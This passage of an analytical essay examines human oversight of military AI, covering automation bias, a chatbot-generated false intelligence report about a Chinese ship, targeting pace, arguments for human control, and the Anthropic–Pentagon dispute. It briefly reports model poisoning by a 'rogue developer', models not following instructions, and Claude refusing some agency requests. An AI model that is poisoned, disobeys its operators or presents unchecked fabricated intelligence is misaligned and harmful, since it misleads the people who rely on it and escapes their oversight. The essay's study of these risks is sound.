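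The figures on algorithm aversion are harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, 44 per cent of them with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials. The researchers report 516, so their total seems to include trials where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were right from the start, and so had no reason to change their answer, were apparently counted as rejecting right advice. If so, the reported rejection rate of 44.4 per cent greatly overstates how often cadets ignored good advice.

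The experiment probably also made automation bias less likely than it would be in the field. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting system may show its recommendation first. The advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would tolerate. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, since people without advice had no chance to revise their answers. Identifying an aircraft from a printed guide is also much simpler than judging what an enemy intends, so the results are weak evidence about most of what a commander does. Over-reliance did vary between groups in the experiment, so armies may be able to reduce it.

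### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed in the CNN exclusive *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it.

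Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and stopped the operation.

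One anonymous source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. The term fits the analyst if he or she accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it, but the published accounts leave this unclear. The officers who received the report made a different mistake. They relied on a document that looked like any other intelligence report, apparently without knowing that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Unlike the cadets at West Point, they could not take account of how well tested their adviser was, because the report's format hid where its main claim came from.

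The number of people who handle a report is also a poor guide to how well it was checked. Suppose four people approve a report in turn. If each independently checks it against the original manifest and catches half of all errors, only one error in sixteen will get past all four. But if they all read only the finished report, the later approvals may add little, as may have happened with the reports Ramos received in Khowst.

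Intelligence officers made such errors before AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to question their data or explain its uncertainty. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

CNN's sources also described conditions that could lead to more errors of this kind. According to Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*, AI puts analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster, and younger analysts may trust it too readily. The point about younger analysts does not contradict the West Point results, because that study compared cadets with civilians of the same age, not with older officers. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that the US government has no single standard for checking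 AI-produced information.

The case also supports human review. People discovered the error before anyone boarded the ship, and they could do so because the operation took time to prepare.

### When the machine sets the pace

Reviewers often have too little time to check each recommendation properly. Suppose a system produces 60 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes five minutes. One reviewer can check 12 an hour. The commander can find four more reviewers, let 48 recommendations wait, or cut each check to one minute. If targets are moving and no more reviewers are available, the commander will be tempted to shorten the checks. The rate of recommendations then determines how long a person thinks about each strike, although nobody has judged one minute to be enough.

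Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. She testified that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. Besides Delta, Ukraine uses programs such as GisArta and Kropyva to generate recommendations from sensor data.

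Faster decisions are not necessarily worse. A rocket launcher that has just fired may drive away within minutes, and a staff that deliberates for hours will attack an empty field. Extra time helps the person reviewing a machine's advice only if they have other information to consult. Someone who sees the same blurred image as the machine may learn little by looking at it longer.

The war with Iran showed the volume that AI makes possible. Air Force Times notes that the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Kahn and colleagues report that, before that war, a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System had needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If 20 people each spent 12 hours only checking targets, they would have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. This is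 only an illustration, since planners had probably prepared many of the Iranian targets in advance and more people may have checked them.

One missile that day hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. US military investigators said that American forces were probably responsible. The building had once stood inside a neighbouring naval compound but was walled off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. Sources told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence.

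Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed people for the error. Failing to update a record is a human mistake, but a fast targeting process can also leave people less chance to catch it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by the September hearing, so it remains unclear whether anyone checked the target or how long they had to do so. The school had its own website, which a reviewer might have found with a few minutes to search.

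Software could do some of this checking, since comparing thousands of records with recent images is tedious work that suits a machine better than a tired officer. According to Keating, Palantir, which makes Maven, responded with changes intended to make the system re-examine the intelligence behind a target before recommending it.

Other situations require a person at the scene. The September hearing opened with the case of Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader who met two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Ellison made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. This is one remembered success, like Petrov's, but Ellison relied on an expression he saw at close range. A reviewer at a distant headquarters might have seen only a car and a machine gun.

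### Dividing the thinking between people and machines

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI not only speeds up a staff's work but also spreads cognition, the process of acquiring knowledge, across a network of people, data and machines. In older headquarters, people collected reports, compared them and built a picture of the battle. With AI, machines do much of the sorting and comparing and suggest possible explanations, while people interpret the picture, judge the risks and decide how to act.

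In Pfaff's example, a model flags a formation of enemy armoured vehicles in a valley as unusual, because it is too spread out for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint, or may be protecting something valuable such as air defences. They direct the model to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation, and it revises its assessment as evidence arrives. The model and the soldiers carry out abduction together, since the model finds the surprising fact and the soldiers think of explanations for it.

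Pfaff thinks commanders need a new way to decide when to trust such systems. If a model labels an object as a tank, an operator can check the label against the image. Nobody can check a plan this way before trying it, and even the result may be a poor guide to the plan's quality, because it also depends on luck. Judging output by how well it matches an officer's experience can reinforce the officer's biases. Pfaff therefore proposes measuring how well the whole arrangement of people and machines fits its environment. The measures cover whether the arrangement makes the battlefield easier to understand, helps people form plausible explanations, and produces better decisions with feedback.

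This is a better design target than the model's accuracy alone, but difficulties remain. Staff who no longer assemble the picture themselves may become worse at noticing what is missing from it. If the model also supplied the explanations for the unusual formation, the soldiers might choose between two suggestions and never think of a third. Measuring improvement also requires clear feedback, which wars rarely provide.

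### Supporting a commander's intuition

The philosopher Karina Vold considers how AI might help senior commanders advise political leaders on whether to go to war. She presents her case as devil's advocacy and leaves readers to weigh the benefits against risks such as automation bias and loss of skill. She wants AI to strengthen commanders' intuition without replacing it.

The first is to help commanders limit the number of plans they develop. A 2023 US Army handbook lets a commander who is very short of time develop only one plan, a choice that often rests on intuition. Vold suggests a system could rank many possible plans by terrain, weather, forces and effects on civilians. This would save time, but the commander might overlook a good plan that the system ranks low. He could reduce this risk by sketching his own plan before looking at the ranking, as the cadets had to answer before they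 saw any advice.

Vold also proposes diagrams and predictions to help commanders form a mental model of a campaign, a simplified picture of how events might unfold. This could help them mentally simulate their options. But a wrong assumption may be more persuasive in a clear diagram than as a vague idea. Vold warns that users need to understand that current AI models generate plausible continuations of patterns in past data.

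Vold's last proposal is to use devices such as smart watches to monitor commanders for fatigue and stress. Of the three, this has the clearest link to the evidence on human performance, because people who are short of sleep often do not notice how impaired they are. It also leaves the military judgement to the commander. The data is very personal, though, and she thinks such monitoring should be voluntary. Commanders who fear losing their posts over a bad reading may stop wearing the device.

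### A decision as a process

If people and machines share the thinking in these ways, a decision to use force is better understood as a process than as the moment of approval. People exercise judgement when they choose what data to collect, set the probability at which a system flags a target, and decide how long reviewers may take.

Keating writes that, as the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, although it made errors in as many as 10 per cent of cases. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, commanders made the most important judgement when they chose those levels, and a slower reviewer applying the same standard might have approved many of the same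 strikes.

When a decision is treated as a process, a quick approval can therefore be justified if people have already thought carefully about the rules and the situation matches what they expected. Looking at the whole process can also reveal that nobody thought carefully at any stage. An analyst may assume that the commander will question a report, while the commander assumes that the analyst has checked it. In the Chinese ship case, planners could have thought hard about how China would respond to a boarding and still have acted on a false belief about the cargo.

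Spreading a decision over many people also makes it easier for each of them to deny responsibility. Armies can limit this by naming who vouches for the data, who sets the cutoff and who can stop the process. They also need records that let investigators reconstruct what happened. Joseph Chapa, a former US officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that reconstructing events can be difficult with complex AI systems, and that small changes in their inputs can produce very different outputs.

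Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the same hearing that the Pentagon should collect data on whether AI-assisted systems identify targets correctly. The Pentagon could also collect data on the reviewers. Airports test luggage screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray screens. An army could mix known errors into the recommendations its officers review in exercises, then count how many errors they catch and how many correct recommendations they overturn. Those counts would give the army c and w for its own reviewers, at the pace it expects them to work.

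## The argument for keeping humans in critical decisions, premise by premise

An army that counted its reviewers' errors would be testing one step in the argument for human control. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Critical decisions about force require the abilities to appreciate a novel situation, infer the consequences of acting and anticipate opponents.
2. People have these abilities well enough.
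3. Machines do not.
4. Whoever lacks the abilities that a decision requires should not make it.
5. A person whom an army puts in the decision will use these abilities.

Therefore, humans must remain in critical decisions.

If machines lack the required abilities, that is a reason not to leave critical decisions to them, but it doesn't show that people should be trusted instead. If people lacked the abilities too, the rule about who should decide would disqualify both, and someone would still have to decide whether to fire. The argument therefore also needs the premises that people's abilities are good enough and that people use them when they are involved in the decision.

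### What a decision to strike requires

According to War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether a strike could comply with international law, and a policy adviser consider whether the commander should order it. Suppose intelligence officers find a senior enemy commander in a compound, and the expected civilian harm is within the legal limit. The compound is near a site of great cultural importance, and the man is secretly discussing a ceasefire through a channel that took months to set up. He is about to leave, and nobody knows where he will go. The decision-maker has to see how much the talks matter, infer that a strike would probably end them, and anticipate what the man will do if he lives. Someone who lacked any of these three abilities could easily make the wrong decision.

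Many decisions to use force are simpler. Automated air defences already shoot down incoming missiles within limits people set beforehand. Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that international humanitarian law requires far less human understanding than critics of these weapons assume. Trabucco and Heller give surrender as an example in *Beyond the Ban*. The law protects a fighter who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, so in their view a weapon only has to recognise actions such as waving a white flag or raising both hands. Where recognition is too difficult, an army could restrict the weapon to targets whose status nobody would question.

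Both suggestions leave hard cases. The law also protects fighters who are too badly wounded to fight, and a man lying still beside his rifle may be unconscious or waiting to shoot. The crew of an enemy tank are lawful targets until they climb out with their hands up, so even a restricted weapon has to detect when a target's status changes. But Trabucco and Heller are right that the need for the three abilities varies. It is much greater at the compound than for a ship's gun firing at a missile, so the argument for human control is weaker for the gun.

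### Real soldiers and imagined ones

People sometimes use these abilities impressively, as the firefighter did when he ordered his crew out of the burning house. Heller complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with people who always perform that well. The soldier they imagine also keeps fear and anger out of his decisions and reliably acts on them. Heller thinks psychology has shown that no such soldier exists. He thinks machines should be compared with soldiers as they are.

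Trabucco and Heller describe a case from Afghanistan in which American soldiers saw several people in an area where enemy forces had attacked before. The people were women and girls cutting grass with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. Because they weren't wearing the headscarves, the soldiers assumed they were men. The soldiers also mistook the sickles for guns and inferred from the earlier attacks that another was coming. They killed one of the group and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen.

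Psychologists know some of the causes of such mistakes. Soldiers who expect to meet the enemy tend to see unknown vehicles as hostile. A tank gunner who is operating the gun and listening to orders has less attention left for identifying what is in front of him. In experiments by Jessica Witt and James Brockmole, people who held a gun, as soldiers on patrol nearly always do, were more likely to classify the objects in other people's hands as guns.

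Trabucco and Heller also report that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 tanks and armoured fighting vehicles that American forces lost, or 77 per cent. These figures show that misidentification does great harm, but not how often soldiers misidentify targets. The Gulf War percentage is high partly because other causes destroyed only eight American vehicles. If they had destroyed 300, the same 27 losses would have made up about 8 per cent of the total. To judge whether soldiers identify targets well enough, a researcher would also need to know how many vehicles they identified correctly.

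Trabucco and Heller expect human weaknesses to persist while machines improve, because the known ways of correcting biases require careful analysis, which soldiers in combat seldom have time for. They overlook the help that equipment can give. In the Navy's experiment, a clearer display helped officers identify more of the critical contacts early without requiring them to reason more slowly. The premise that people are good enough could therefore hold for a rested crew with good displays but not for an exhausted patrol.

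### "Not yet" and "never"

Some people who say that machines lack the abilities mean that current machines are not good enough, while others mean that no machine ever could be.

The claim about current machines is easier to defend. Language models have given different answers when researchers repeated a question about escalation, AI forecasters have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and nobody has published a record of how these systems perform against enemies who adapt to them. Because errors in critical decisions are hard to reverse, it is reasonable to expect tests before deployment rather than assume a system works until it fails. But the claim can go out of date quickly. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply within six months, so anyone who bases the argument on machines' present weaknesses has to keep measuring them.

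Anyone who claims that machines will never have the abilities critical decisions require must argue that no improvement could provide them. Ramos makes such a claim about close ground combat, and Johnson considers machine learning's failures in new situations structural. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Trabucco and Heller quote, objected that the law has no definition of a civilian that programmers could translate into code. He also thought the common sense needed to tell civilians from combatants was probably beyond what any computer could calculate. His point about definitions is a strong objection to programs that follow written rules, but systems that learn from examples do not need a definition.

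Another common reason for saying "never" is that machines calculate and do not understand. Suppose this is true, but a machine still handles unfamiliar situations, consequences and opponents as well as the best officers do. It would then have the abilities that critical decisions are supposed to require. Defenders of the argument would have to say that these decisions require understanding itself, as well as everything it helps people do. They may have good reasons for saying so, but those would be moral reasons about who should take a life rather than reasons about ability.

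Heller is too confident in the other direction. He says it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than human soldiers ever will. In their joint article, he and Trabucco claim only that there is reason to expect this eventually, in some combat situations. Part of their evidence is a security system that detects weapons on people walking through a doorway and identifies the type with nearly 95 per cent accuracy. A doorway is a much simpler setting than a street full of armed men, some of whom may be police officers.

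Trabucco and Heller also argue that a machine will not see enemies just because it expects them. But a classifier trained mainly on records of firefights may be too quick to label people "hostile", for much the same reason as a nervous gunner. Its mistakes could also spread further, because every copy of a program is likely to make the same mistake with the same image, whereas if one tired soldier mistakes a sickle for a gun, the next patrol may not.

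### The white van

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, rejects the appeal to human judgement for a different reason. If intelligence links a threat to a white van and little else is known, a soldier who sees one has to rely on context, such as how it moves, when it appears, how close it is to known threats and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area. Defenders of human control often say that nobody can codify such judgement. Santoro answers that if the cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the soldier is instead relying on an intuition distorted by stress, fatigue or incomplete perception, he argues, that intuition is not a reliable basis for a decision to kill.

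A natural reply is Schieman's point that nobody can list in advance which facts will be relevant. This is a stronger objection to writing the judgement down as rules than to training a model, because a model can learn which features matter without a list, as face recognition shows. The model still needs sensors that record the relevant fact and enough experience to interpret it. Suppose local drivers have begun avoiding a street because of a rumour about a bomb. A soldier who talks to shopkeepers may know about the rumour and understand why a van turned off, but a drone's camera will record only the turn.

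Santoro's reasoning also leaves out the possibility that people can interpret a cue correctly the first time they meet it, by reasoning from general knowledge. Petrov reasoned this way about the five missiles, so his doubt was not merely a product of stress. It was also not a pattern learned from past data, because he had no records of real nuclear attacks.

This is a good reason not to trust a rulebook or a narrow classifier with every decision, but it doesn't show that machines will never be able to judge what is relevant. A general-purpose model can also apply broad knowledge to a new case, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that some models can work out unfamiliar rules for themselves. Researchers would need to test whether they can do so when an enemy is trying to mislead them.

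Santoro considers the objection that combat is too varied for any set of training data to cover. He asks why one operator under extreme time pressure would do better than a model with extensive data in a situation the model cannot handle. An operator might, if he can draw on knowledge that the model lacks. Otherwise, Santoro's doubt is justified. Santoro also argues that rules set in advance matter most in novel and ambiguous situations. This is harder to accept, because the people who set the rules had other situations in mind. They could require a system to hold fire and call for help in unfamiliar situations, but that would help only if the system could detect that a situation was unfamiliar. At a checkpoint, holding fire could also get the soldiers killed.

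Santoro would still have people decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against wrong strikes, which amounts to setting the threshold for striking. During operations, they would look for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a gradual change in the targets it attacked, rather than approve each strike. Fitts and colleagues warned that people make poor monitors, and their warning applies to this job, although Santoro expects software to help.

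### Comparing errors like for like

The rule that whoever lacks the required abilities should not decide is too simple, because abilities are a matter of degree. Applied strictly, it would remove a lieutenant who had been awake for 24 hours, even if everyone who could replace him was worse. It is more sensible to give the decision to whichever available person or machine is likely to make it best. Evidence that one of them has failings does not by itself favour the other.

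Trabucco and Heller propose research to compare soldiers with machines. For each principle of humanitarian law, researchers would identify the mental tasks a combatant has to perform, measure how well soldiers and machines perform them now, and estimate how far each could improve. They would then work out which does better in which situations. In one example, a civilian truck is carrying building supplies near enemy forces. The combatant has to recognise a vehicle, see that it is a truck, see that it is civilian, and determine that it is carrying building supplies and not ammunition. When Trabucco and Heller wrote, they knew of no systematic comparison of this kind.

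An overall score would not be enough to compare soldiers with a machine, because it could hide how each performs in unusual encounters. For example, soldiers might decide wrongly in 4 per cent of ordinary encounters and 20 per cent of unusual ones, while a machine might decide wrongly in 1 per cent of ordinary encounters and 40 per cent of unusual ones.

| Encounters | Soldiers' errors | Machine's errors | Errors if the machine handles ordinary encounters and soldiers handle unusual ones |
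|---|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary, 100 unusual | 56 | 49 | 29 |
| 800 ordinary, 200 unusual | 72 | 88 | 48 |

The machine makes fewer errors than the soldiers when a tenth of encounters are unusual, and more when a fifth are. An enemy who understood this could try to make more encounters unusual. Dividing the work between the machine and the soldiers produces the fewest errors in both rows, but only if someone can tell which encounters are unusual. If half of the unusual encounters in the first row were wrongly left to the machine, the total would rise from 29 errors to 39, which is still fewer than if the machine or the soldiers handled every encounter.

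Such results could create a legal duty to use machines. Trabucco and Heller conclude that a state would have to use autonomous weapons if it had them and they would spare more civilians than soldiers would, because the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapons. The argument would be strong if the evidence came from conditions like those of the planned attack, but a good record at sea would not oblige a state to use the weapon in a city.

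### Whether people in the decision use their judgement

Some evidence suggests that people use their judgement when a machine advises them. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship after looking more closely at the intelligence, and West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice in the aircraft experiment. But the officials and cadets had something to check, which many reviewers may not have.

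The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, examines this problem in its comments on a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* describes systems that merge several analyses, each of which used to involve a person, into one recommendation. The reviewer can then do little except decide whether to trust the system. Even a conscientious reviewer may be unable to find an error without seeing the assumptions behind the recommendation.

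The ICRC recommends giving users enough time to deliberate and another source to check a system's output against. It notes that militaries already recognise "tactical patience", or slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. War on the Rocks suggests using a second AI to challenge each recommended strike on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Armies should test this idea, but a second system that relied on the same data could repeat the first one's mistake, just as the reports on the ridge in Khowst may have shared one false assumption. The way an army organises people's work heavily affects whether they use their judgement, so a law that requires only a human signature cannot guarantee that they do.

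### Reasons that do not depend on ability

If tests eventually showed that a machine was better at all three abilities than the officers who would otherwise decide, the premise that machines lack these abilities would be false. The argument from ability would then no longer support keeping a human in the decision, though there could still be good reasons to do so based on responsibility, dignity, law or legitimacy.

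One premise is that a person should be answerable for every killing. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* considers weapons that keep learning after deployment. Testers might certify such a weapon, but its behaviour could then change in combat, which would make it hard to say who was responsible for a mistake. Existing weapons already raise part of this problem. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and investigators found a computer chip and cameras on board but apparently no antenna for remote control.

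Santoro replies that military justice already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and that the same distinctions can cover engineers and procurement officers. Heller also thinks critics exaggerate the gap in accountability. Their replies are most convincing for predictable weapons. It would be unfair to blame a commander for behaviour that neither he nor the developers could have foreseen, so the argument from responsibility depends partly on reliability.

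The argument from dignity does not depend on how well the machine performs. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than people. He wanted a human to decide afresh each time. Heller answers that the weapon does not decide anything, because people have already decided which kinds of target it will attack. He and Trabucco add that if such weapons complied with the law better than soldiers do, banning them would mean accepting more deaths so that humans could do the killing.

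Heyns could reply that choosing a category of targets is different from considering the particular person about to die. But an artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't consider that person either. Heller thinks critics have an outdated picture of war in which most killing is face to face. Anyone who accepts Heyns's standard has to condemn much of modern warfare or explain why an autonomous weapon is worse than artillery.

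The ICRC argues that under existing law, humans must make legal determinations, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive, however sophisticated software becomes. They may use computer analyses to help. This is a claim about who bears a duty, so a more accurate machine would not refute it. However, states could change the law, and Trabucco and Heller think the existing duty to take precautions may sometimes require using autonomous weapons.

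Legitimacy is another reason, since a government's authority to choose war aims does not come from its skill at choosing them. War on the Rocks extends this point to alliances, arguing that restraint and independent scrutiny maintain public consent at home and trust between allies. Heller is most persuaded by a related objection, that democratic governments might find it easier to go to war if machines replaced soldiers and also killed fewer civilians. He adds that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect. Unlike the argument from ability, this objection becomes stronger as the machines improve.

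### American rules and nuclear weapons

Official policies often combine these reasons without saying which matters most. The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that users can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), this requirement was still in place in the summer of 2026 but lacked a clear definition. Santoro points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every use of force. The word "appropriate" allows both Santoro's design, in which people set the rules beforehand, and one in which an officer approves each strike.

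In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the directive's phrase into law. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon's testing office would check that it worked against adaptive adversaries. These requirements mostly concern reliability. The bill would also require commanders to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which is a matter of principle. It calls for the military to make the greatest possible use of the technology, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two thirds. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress had not agreed on a final defence bill by mid-November.

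The Senate draft would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It makes no exception for systems that pass a test, but it would still let the military use AI to choose nuclear targets. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the American account of their meeting gave no reason. A government could accept this commitment because it distrusts the machines or because it thinks only a political leader may make that decision. The difference would matter only if the machines became trustworthy.

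### The Red Cross and the UN talks

In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty but left the possibility open. The ICRC called this a missed opportunity. It wants binding rules that ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict all others.

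The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons rests on reliability, because it would not cover a weapon that engineers had made predictable. The proposed ban on targeting people rests only partly on reliability. Trabucco and Heller quote an earlier paper in which the ICRC argued that protecting civilians and wounded fighters requires difficult, highly contextual legal assessments by humans. This argument includes two claims, that the assessments are difficult and depend on context, and that humans must make them. If machines became good at such assessments, the ICRC would lose one of its reasons for the ban but could still defend it by appealing to legal duty and ethics.

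### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, have argued since early 2026 about who may limit the military use of AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses. Its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He objected to mass domestic surveillance mainly on principle, saying that it is incompatible with democratic values.

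Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He also wrote that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. He was making the "not yet" version of the claim about machines and also claiming that people are good enough, but his statement includes no test results for either claim. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on improving reliability.

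The Pentagon also had concerns about reliability, but they differed from Anthropic's doubt that its model would select targets well enough. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* quotes the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, who worried that a "rogue developer" might poison the model and that models might not follow instructions. The department argued in court that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

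The two sides also disagree about who has the authority to limit military use. By demanding all lawful uses, the Pentagon in effect claims that the law and the government should set the limits, not a supplier. Amodei partly agrees, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the military and that his company's two exceptions concern broad areas of use. Better targeting software or a more obedient model would not settle whether a company may impose such exceptions.

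In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let it exclude the company's products from defence contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal court in California ruled one unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. It considered the Pentagon's concerns reasonable, partly because Claude had refused some requests at one agency and Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use.

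Seventeen former national security officials have since urged the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling would discourage companies from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 18 November that the administration opposed a rehearing by the full court. The judges had to decide whether the designations were lawful, so their rulings are not evidence about how well Claude or a soldier would choose targets.

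Anthropic's distinction between partly and fully autonomous weapons also depends on the people involved in a decision using their judgement. The company accepts partly autonomous weapons, and War on the Rocks reports that the Maven system used Claude to help generate and prioritise targets in the war with Iran. If officers approved such targets without examining them, the use Anthropic allows would differ little in practice from the use it refuses. Anthropic may be unable to tell whether they did, since Defense One reports that the company's officials learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan a raid into Venezuela in January.
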